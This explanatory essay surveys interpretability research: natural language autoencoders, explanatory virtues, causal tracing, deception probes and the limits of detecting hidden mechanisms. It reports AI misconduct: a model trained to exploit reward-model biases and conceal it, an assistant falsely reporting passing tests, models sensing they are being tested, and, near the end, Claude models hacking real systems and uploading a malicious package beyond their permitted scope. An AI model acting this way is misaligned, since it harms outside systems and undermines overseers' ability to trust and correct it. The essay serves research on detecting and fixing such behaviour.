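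The method would depend heavily on coverage. If the explanation of normal behaviour is too narrow, harmless but unusual outputs will set off alarms. An explanation that covers 99.9% of ten million uses would still produce 10,000 alarms. If researchers broaden the explanation until the alarms stop, it may also cover the photograph, which would then not be flagged.

Nobody has yet tested how serious this trade-off is. Winer says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he couldn't say how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to explain why models perform well.

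## Whether people can understand and use the explanation

The explanations ARC is looking for only have to work inside an estimator, but most people who ask why a model did something want an answer they can read. A complete list of the network's weights is perfectly faithful but doesn't help them. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, so reading one every second would take about 250 years.

### What makes one explanation better than another

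If faithfulness were all that mattered, no explanation would be better than a list of the network's weights. *Evaluating Explanations*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi published in May 2025, sets out other grounds for preferring one explanation to another. They call these *explanatory virtues*, and they count a property as a virtue only if explanations that have it are more likely to be true, other things being equal. Researchers need such grounds because explanations that look valid can contradict each other, as happened when two teams analysed the same small task and described mechanisms that couldn't both be right.

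The virtues come from four traditions in the philosophy of science. In the Bayesian tradition, an explanation $E$ makes some data more probable than others. It is *accurate* if it gives a high probability, $P(x \mid E)$, to the data $x$ that researchers have observed. It is *precise* if it concentrates its predictions on a few possibilities. "The model refuses some requests" is very imprecise because it fits almost any record of a model's behaviour. "The model refuses every request that mentions poison" is much more precise because many possible records would contradict it.

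An explanation can also connect observations that would otherwise look separate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this *co-explanation*:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)} .$$

Suppose two requests differ only in their wording, and an explanation implies that the model will treat them alike but not whether it will refuse. The probability that the model refuses is then one half for each request, and also one half for both together. If the requests were unrelated, the probability of two refusals would be one quarter. The explanation has therefore doubled the probability of two refusals, which is one bit of co-explanation. *Unification* is the average co-explanation over the data that the explanation leads us to expect.

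The philosopher Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. An explanation is *fruitful* if it gives a high probability to data that nobody had when it was proposed. Simplicity can be measured in at least three ways: by the number of things an explanation assumes exist (*parsimony*), the number of bits needed to write it down (*conciseness*, or description length), or the length of the shortest program that could produce it (*complexity*).

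From the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the idea that a good explanation is *hard to vary*. They define this as being at a local maximum of

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ is a measure of the explanation's complexity. This means that no small edit improves the fit by more than it adds to the complexity. The nomological tradition, which goes back to Hempel and Oppenheim, favours explanations that appeal to general laws.

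By these standards, current methods have different weaknesses. Clustering similar inputs gives a simple, testable account but doesn't identify causes. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and explain many activations with one dictionary, but their explanations can be too easy to vary because some features hardly affect the model's output and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuits identify causes and make testable predictions, but researchers usually explain one task at a time, and finding a component that two tasks share doesn't count in an explanation's favour. Compact proofs do best because they reward explanations that are both accurate and simple.

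These verdicts come from a rubric and the authors' judgement. Nobody has calculated the formulas for real explanations of a language model, and it isn't clear how anyone would do so for an explanation in ordinary English. The criticism of circuits still seems right to me. Induction heads are among the field's best findings largely because they help explain many behaviours at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a researcher who only lists a model's features to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how they evolved or interact.

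### When a shorter description is less accurate

An explanation's virtues can conflict, most often simplicity and accuracy. Suppose we want to describe which requests a model refuses. A short rule takes 20 bits to write down and is right 90% of the time, while a longer rule with several exceptions takes 120 bits and is right 99% of the time. To reproduce the whole record of which requests the model refused from either rule, we also have to list the cases the rule gets wrong, and more mistakes take more bits to list.

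| | Bits for the rule | Total bits, 100 requests | Total bits, 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 20 | 67 | 489 |
| Long rule | 120 | 128 | 201 |

With 100 requests, the exceptions add more length than they save, so the short rule gives the shorter total description. With 1,000 requests, the long rule gives a much shorter total. If we measure complexity by the length of the rule, the total is Deutsch's quantity with the sign reversed, so the short rule is no longer hard to vary once we have enough data. A person who has to remember the rule might still reasonably prefer the short one.

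The choice of measure can also make an explanation look simpler than it is. Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder's simplicity by the number of features active at once, which is a form of parsimony. By that measure, one active feature from a dictionary of about a billion is simpler than two from a dictionary of 32,768, even though naming the active features takes 30 bits in both cases. *Evaluating Explanations* reports that judging autoencoders by description length instead discourages splitting broad features into needlessly narrow ones, gives researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and makes the best explanation unique. Training may still fail to find that explanation, as the differences between dictionaries trained with different random seeds suggest.

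Description length also depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure it relative to background knowledge, $B$, and write it as $|E|_B$. "The model activates Texas, then Austin" is a short explanation for someone who knows about American states and a much longer one for someone who doesn't. Measuring description length therefore can't fully show whether people understand an explanation.

### The prediction test

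A more direct approach is to see whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{input and explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{input alone}).$$

The comparison with the input alone is essential because people can often guess a model's answer from the question. When the new inputs are altered versions of the original, researchers call the test *counterfactual simulatability*. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues gave the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers yes for penguins. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader.

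Chen and colleagues found that language models' explanations of their own answers often led to wrong predictions of this kind. The explanations people found most plausible did not lead to better predictions. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found something similar in 2020 when they asked people to predict the decisions of text and tabular classifiers with and without several popular kinds of explanation. Only a few of the combinations they tried clearly helped, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

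Both studies are a reason not to judge an explanation by asking readers whether it makes sense to them. This matters more now that researchers can produce explanations of activations in fluent English.

### Turning activations into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented a method that Anthropic had already used to examine new models before release. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the dictionary features. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

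- The *verbaliser* receives a single activation at a point where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short passages about it.
- The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation.

Training adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \big[\,\|h - R(z)\|^2\,\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text that the verbaliser $V$ writes about it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by having its errors corrected directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which texts that lead to better reconstructions become more likely.

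This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser learned its readable style in an earlier stage of training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and the verbaliser learned to produce similar descriptions. A penalty then keeps it from drifting too far from that style. In some early runs without that earlier stage, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

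For three Claude models, the finished NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. To check for a private code between the two modules, the researchers paraphrased the text, shuffled its passages and translated it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. On five tests with known answers, the descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. On one test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. These tests can show that NLAs improve, but they can't show that NLAs are needed, because an ordinary language model that read the full input would probably do well on all five.

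Interventions provide better evidence. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. At the end of the line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, so the text captured something about the plan but probably not all of it.

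NLAs also invent things. One was given a passage on Korean history and named a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred over several neighbouring words. They could check these claims against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check, as Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges.

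### How a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is what training rewards. For example, the verbaliser might write that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to identify the activation. If so, we could replace the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would stay the same. In other cases the second claim does affect the reconstruction, but training then rewards it for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not the claim is true.

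One result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to count against this. When they deleted individual claims from the texts, removing true claims worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the passage also worsened it more than removing unrelated ones, as we would expect if closeness is what counts. The effects were noisy, and the researchers tested only claims about the passage, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

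*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which written accounts of a network's activations were excellent at showing which activation they came from but poor at showing which account of it was true. Across 40 conversations, the true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent versions in which one, two or four claims had been made false, it won only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

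The same gap affects a more worrying use of NLAs, finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested. NLA texts suggested that the model had this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. The figure generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from test awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that it could be a representation of how artificial the prompt looks, which would respond to the same changes, so the experiments don't show that the model *believes* it is being tested.

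Longer training won't necessarily make the explanations more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B through training. Results on all of the paper's tests improved at first. Later, the texts became less useful for working out when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

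Researchers have tried two kinds of repair. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Doing this throughout training made the verbaliser's claims more accurate but vaguer. In one case, the model's input was an announcement of a Korean language event with gift cards from Cornell University. The standard NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the reward throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only briefly at the end of training also made the claims more accurate, and the text became only slightly vaguer.

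Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead changes the reconstruction to reward a text according to how probable it makes the real activation. Suppose an activation is a single number. One text implies that it is either −1 or 1, with equal chances, and another implies a bell curve around 0 with the same spread. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so ordinary training scores the two texts equally even though the first rules out 0. In three families of open models, standard training made texts more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Chen's method kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

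### Finding a hidden motive

A description can contain false claims and still help someone find the truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a practical task. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers at Anthropic had deliberately corrupted. Those researchers had trained it on documents about a made-up Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

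An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the auditor. To win, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in reward models. Without access to the training data, auditors won 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a reference to reward model biases in the NLA's text.

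This is an improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. It also depended on which layer the NLAs were trained on, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer included particular biases but not the idea that connected them. Auditors who could search the early training documents often found the fake study almost immediately, and NLAs gave them no further advantage.

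### Predicting ordinary behaviour

The prediction test gave a less encouraging result. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of the test, built from behaviour that models show without special training. An AI investigator looks for surprising responses, edits the prompts and measures how the responses change. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", and Gemma gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30.

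Another AI, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the original conversation. Others could also query an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for both models studied and for predictors from three companies. Claude Fable 5 also worked overnight to find better ways of using the tools, but the result didn't change.

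The predictors paid attention to the tools. NLA texts sometimes helped, but they were off the point or misleading often enough to cancel the benefit. The texts almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the edit mattered, they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect only 0.6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why NLAs helped in the audit but not here. A reference to reward models stands out when the conversation is about recipes. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually something already in the prompt, such as the word "max", which the predictor can see without a tool. The predictor still needs to identify which words made the difference, and the NLA's text doesn't show that.

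The test has limits. The predictors could read activations but couldn't change them or edit the prompt, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. Some outcomes may have been impossible to predict, and most behaviours were simpler than those that worry safety researchers. The predictors were AI models rather than people, though it's hard to see why people would get more out of thousands of words of NLA text than Opus 4.8 did. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive evidence.

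Success on the prediction test wouldn't guarantee understanding either. In the same project, the researchers trained Qwen models on the results of these experiments. The models became about as good as Opus 4.8 at answering yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change their own behaviour. When the researchers trained two small models on each other's results, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. So good prediction didn't require special access to the model's internals or an explanation that anyone could read.

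### Whether there is anything understandable to find

Better tools will only help if networks have explanations that people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that they do the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. The conjecture is that if a network learns algorithms that work on new data, people can understand them. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without this assumption.

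The main reason for optimism that people can understand a neural network is that a network which generalises must have learned regularities, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. This suggests that a description shorter than the full list of weights exists, but it could still be far too long for a person to understand, or depend on concepts that nobody has.

In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from the interaction of a huge number of parts. They think we shouldn't expect to compress such a system into a mechanistic account that a person could grasp. They would rather study networks from the top down, through higher-level patterns, much as meteorologists study storms without following every molecule.

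Rough arithmetic supports their case. A book of 500,000 words contains about 5 million bits, at 10 bits per word. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 128 billion bits, at 16 bits each. Even if only 1% of that were essential to the model's behaviour and impossible to compress further, it would fill about 250 such books.

An optimist can reply that much of this information consists of facts, such as the names of presidents, while the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is about algorithms. We can understand how a telephone directory works without memorising the numbers. I think this reply works for factual recall. It is less convincing for an ability such as judging whether a sentence sounds rude, which may depend on thousands of small regularities with no simple rule behind them. If most of what a language model does is like that, there is no clear line between the stored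 information and the algorithm that uses it.

Neither side has decisive evidence. Researchers have found short, accurate explanations for tiny networks and for narrow behaviours of larger ones, but not for a whole language model. Their failure so far doesn't prove that no such explanation exists. The outputs of ARC's logic circuit, for example, looked like a coincidence until someone noticed that one half was the opposite of the other. Optimists could settle the question by producing an explanation, but pessimists are unlikely ever to settle it with a proof, because no general procedure can prove that a large object has no shorter description.

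What people can understand may also change. If description length depends on what the reader knows, teaching the reader new concepts can make an explanation shorter. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, and used example positions to teach them to four grandmasters. All four then got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would play in new positions that involved the same concepts. The study was very small, and the grandmasters were among the best chess players in the world.

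## From a correct finding to a safety conclusion

An explanation that people can read and have tested carefully still only describes a mechanism. To decide whether to release a model, someone has to get from that description to a claim about risk. Suppose a company discovers that its coding assistant sometimes tells users that their software passed its tests when it failed. Researchers find an internal pattern that is active in those cases, label it "deception", and show that the model reports the failures honestly when they suppress the pattern. The company concludes that with the pattern suppressed, the assistant won't deceive users about its work. This argument has five premises:

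1. The pattern produces the false reports, and doesn't merely have the power to change them.
2. Nothing else in the model produces them.
3. The inputs in real use resemble the inputs in the tests.
4. The pattern is what its label says it is.
5. The result would change what the company does.

The conclusion depends on the first four claims, and the last determines whether it was worth reaching. If each of the first four has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. If one of them is false, the assistant might still be honest, but the research would no longer be a good reason to think so.

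### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Research on editing facts shows that people can easily confuse finding what produces a behaviour with being able to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how language models complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". They added noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" until it no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Using this method, called causal tracing, they identified mainly MLP blocks in the middle of the network. With a second method, ROME, they changed the weights of one such block so that the model gave a different city. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

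Peter Hase and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), mostly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it picks out. For each fact, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit to that layer worked, and found almost no relationship between the two. Some layers were better places to edit, whatever the fact. The choice of layer alone accounted for about 95% of the variation in the success of ROME's edits, and the tracing results for the particular fact added almost nothing. Tracing was also little help in choosing the layer for the other kinds of edit they tried, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it.

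Editing a layer can override a fact that the layer doesn't store, because later layers use whatever the edited layer adds to the running total. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact was stored. Barez and colleagues illustrate ROME with an imaginary web service whose model reveals an administrator's password after a secret trigger. Causal tracing picks a layer, and an edit to that layer makes the model stop before it gives the password. The edit might well work, but its success wouldn't show that the backdoor had been in that layer.

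Later results are mixed. In 2025 Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch searched for the best possible edits at chosen places in a model, and found that edits at randomly chosen places could change its behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Phillip Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which components to edit. The best results came from editing the components that look up a fact, which the researchers had identified by studying the steps of factual recall. These edits held up better when the researchers asked about the fact in a different format or tried to retrain the model to remember it. So knowing where a mechanism is may help, provided the evidence for its location is stronger than causal tracing provides.

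For the cases it has tested, the company can reasonably ignore where the false reports come from as long as they stop, because the evidence there is the model's behaviour. But it looked for a mechanism to learn about cases that nobody had tested. For those, it would have to show that the pattern leads to false reports at the strengths it reaches without interference. Anthropic had some evidence of this kind in the harmful-intent study, because the researchers measured how the patterns interact in an attention head as well as the effect of steering against one of them.

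### Components that take over

Even if the pattern does produce the false reports, the model may have another way to produce them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. They estimated how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the right answer. When they ablated a layer, the score often fell by much less than its estimated contribution, because a later attention layer began to contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less once the score had dropped. Developers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training, which could cause it to develop backups, but this model wasn't trained that way.

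Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that several families of models also compensate for the loss of single attention heads, on ordinary text as well as on special prompts. The compensation was incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Some of it came from rescaling rather than from a backup component. These models rescale their running total before they produce an answer, so when one contribution disappears, the others count for more. This alone could make up for as much as 30% of a head's direct contribution.

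If a backup took over completely as soon as researchers suppressed the "deception" pattern, the false reports would continue and the company would notice. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an immediate backup, at least on the prompts tested. It is much weaker evidence against a route that only other prompts activate, or one that appears after more training. Barez and colleagues cite researchers who argue that safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, so later training on unrelated tasks can bring it back.

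The company can best defend its result by trying to overturn it. It can suppress the pattern, search for prompts that bring back the false reports, and measure how much retraining it takes to restore them. Barez and colleagues describe a test of this kind on models with 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of the training data. The models still resisted learning the dangerous material after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of it. Nobody had to find a circuit to get this result.

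### Finding a danger sign and ruling one out

Claims of absence, such as "nothing else in the model produces false reports", are much harder to support than claims that something is there. If researchers find a mechanism for deception and confirm what it does, they have learned something definite, but if they find nothing, the model may be honest or their tools may have missed the mechanism. Sparse autoencoders, for example, leave part of the activations unexplained, and nobody can be sure that part is unimportant. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used this point in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, to argue that interpretability is unlikely to show with high reliability that a superhuman system isn't deceiving people. He thinks the same of every other current approach, and still considers interpretability worth having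 as one of several imperfect safeguards.

The size of the asymmetry depends on how often a search finds a mechanism that is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that a search finds the mechanism 30% of the time if it is there and raises a false alarm 1% of the time if it isn't. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 10% to 77%, while a clean result lowers it only to 7.3%. For a clean result to lower it to 1%, the search would have to find 91% of such mechanisms. Five clean searches, each with the original 30% success rate, would lower it to about 2%, but only if their failures were unrelated. Five searches that all use the same sparse autoencoder would probably miss the same mechanisms.

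Barez and colleagues give two examples of how failing to find signs of deception can mislead researchers. In one, researchers report that they found no deception circuit, but their analysis covered only 30% of the model's computations. In the other, a safety team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds none that contributes to deception, but it has missed features with harmless descriptions that do. Researchers can also be misled when they study a simpler stand-in for the model, such as one built from learned features. The stand-in can compute the same outputs in a different way, so the absence of a deception circuit there doesn't show that the model has none.

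Researchers have also missed important structure in networks far smaller than a language model. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learned a family of mathematical operations. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that included them. All three teams had complete access to the networks and knew exactly what task the networks performed.

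Claims of absence can still be useful if they are narrow. Barez and colleagues recommend stating what the search covered, for instance that researchers found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of importance scores. It would also help to know how often the same search finds problems that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. Even then, problems that arise naturally could be harder to find than planted ones.

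### Inputs that nobody tested

The company tested its intervention on certain programs and prompts, but its customers will use the assistant for other things. An intervention's effect can depend heavily on such differences. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues studied steering in two open chat models. The effects varied greatly even among similar prompts, and for some behaviours steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. When the researchers changed the surrounding instructions, many steering directions kept working, but some became unreliable.

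Barez and colleagues point out that a steering direction chosen to reduce toxic language in standard tests may fail on new slang or in other languages, and the developer may get no warning. They recommend checking such interventions continuously in real use, testing them against people who try to defeat them, and falling back on more cautious responses if they begin to fail.

Understanding the mechanism should help here more than a list of test results. Suppose the researchers learn that the pattern responds to a conflict between failed tests and a user's request for good news. Then it shouldn't matter whether the program is in Python or Java, but it should matter how eager the user sounds. The company can check both predictions on prompts designed to prove them wrong. If the predictions hold, the company has some reason to expect the intervention to work in a programming language it hasn't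 tried. It will know much less about situations in which the assistant has some other reason to mislead the user.

### What would justify calling it "deception"

The label matters because the company drew a conclusion about deception from an experiment on false reports of test results. Williams and colleagues distinguish deception, which means intentionally causing a false belief, from lying, which usually means asserting something one doesn't believe. A person can deceive without lying, for example by leaving something out. Someone who makes a mistake, tells a joke or plays a part in a story says false things without lying or deceiving.

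In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B. One set of training examples contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this too weak for a robust defence.

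These are impressive results for a detector, but a direction that represents something other than deception could produce them too. A direction learned from instructions to be deceptive might represent the intention to mislead, but it might also represent playing a dishonest character, or text about dishonesty. To tell these apart, researchers could check whether the direction is active when the model writes a villain's lines in a play, when it makes an honest mistake, and when it misleads someone with true statements. A direction for deception should be active only in the last case.

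Williams and colleagues argue that the label also depends on whether the model has something like beliefs and intentions. They recount a debate about probes that could tell true statements from false ones. One well-known paper presented these probes as evidence that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that such probes failed to generalise properly. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that fits its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with better datasets and with interventions to test whether the model used the information. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief-like representations, which a model can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use.

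To justify the label on its coding assistant, the company would want evidence that the model represents the tests as having failed, that it represents the user as likely to believe they passed, and that this expected false belief helps produce the report. Without evidence for the last point, the model might only be repeating the kind of positive summaries that scored well in training. It could then stop making false reports about tests and still deceive users elsewhere through a different mechanism.

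Some people prefer a definition of deception that doesn't depend on the model's mind, under which a model deceives if it regularly gives answers that predictably mislead users. Williams and colleagues reply that the case for looking inside a model to find deception assumes a definition in which internal states matter as well as effects. The simpler definition is still good enough for flagging responses. A company can reasonably investigate every response that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe flags without settling whether Llama has intentions.

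Even a well-supported label doesn't determine what a developer should do. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that researchers might call deceptive. One makes the model detect oversight by regulators and hide its ability to write malware. Another makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures. The third makes it withhold a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and trouble breathing, and tell them to seek emergency care. Williams and colleagues would remove the first and keep the other two. By their own definition, the circuit for home addresses isn't deceptive unless it also causes a false belief, for instance by making the model claim not to know an address. But their example shows that removing every circuit that conceals information would make the model more dangerous in some respects.

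### When a result changes a decision

Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that its assistant will seriously deceive users, and would cancel the release only if that chance were above 10%. A proposed study could lower the estimate to 2% at most, or raise it to 8% at most. The company would release the assistant in either case, so the study can't affect this decision, however good it is.

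The study might still affect other decisions, such as what to test next or which training data to replace. Research can also prove useful years later in ways nobody could have predicted. But someone who offers a finding as a reason to release a model should be able to name a result that would have counted against releasing it.

The same condition is missing from the framework that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026. They think a strong method should do well on all five of the framework's dimensions, and they ask researchers to report the results for each, including unfavourable ones. Suppose a company studies the circuit that makes its model refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and gets the results in the right-hand column.

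| Dimension | What it tests | Imaginary result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a component's importance score matches the effect of intervening on it | The correlation is 0.95. |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the components account for | They account for 97% of refusals. |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives new random seeds, settings and wordings | Nearly every repetition finds the same circuit. |
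| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Removing them stops almost all refusals and changes little else. |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation | People predict 92% of refusals correctly, up from 70%. |

The company now has to decide whether to publish the model's weights. It already knows that anyone who downloads them can retrain the model until it stops refusing, so the decision depends on how much information about biological weapons the model contains and how much that information would help an attacker. The circuit explains why the model refuses but gives no evidence about either question, so the finding could pass all five tests without affecting the decision.

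The framework covers part of the argument from a mechanism to safety. Causal validity concerns whether the mechanism produces the behaviour, and completeness concerns whether anything else does. Stability includes rewording the prompts, a milder change than the move from tests to real use. Human interpretability includes whether different people understand an explanation in the same way, but they could all read it as "deception" and be wrong. All five dimensions are measured on a behaviour that the researchers choose at the start, and no part of the framework checks whether a decision depends on that behaviour. Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point, and acknowledge that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that testing every dimension could take too many resources for large studies.

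They acknowledge the larger gap, which is that the step from understanding a model's mechanisms to making it safer is largely untested. They want researchers to show that a method helps with a task such as detecting deception, and that other methods couldn't do the task just as well. They also expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. That expectation may be right, but it relies on the same largely untested step.

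### Explaining the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The company needed to explain the models' behaviour to decide what to fix. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly, so the models could reach the real internet.

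In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly included the claim that the internet around it was simulated.

When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. If so, the main remedy would be to isolate the tests properly. But if Mythos 5 had reasons to doubt that the internet was simulated and explained them away, Anthropic would also have to change its training, and couldn't rely on monitoring that takes what a model writes at face value. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability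 team priorities update* that investigations like this often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Most of the evidence came from the model's behaviour. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also reran the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when it was told outright in a message that it had reached the live internet, and even then it looked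 for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, also attacked a real system, belonging to a company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. Mythos 5 had dismissed signs that its surroundings were real, whereas Opus 4.7 acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system, from about 69% of runs to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A developer who knew only that both models had attacked real systems might have tried the same remedy for both.

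Anthropic then looked for internal evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The researchers also used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The model called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real.

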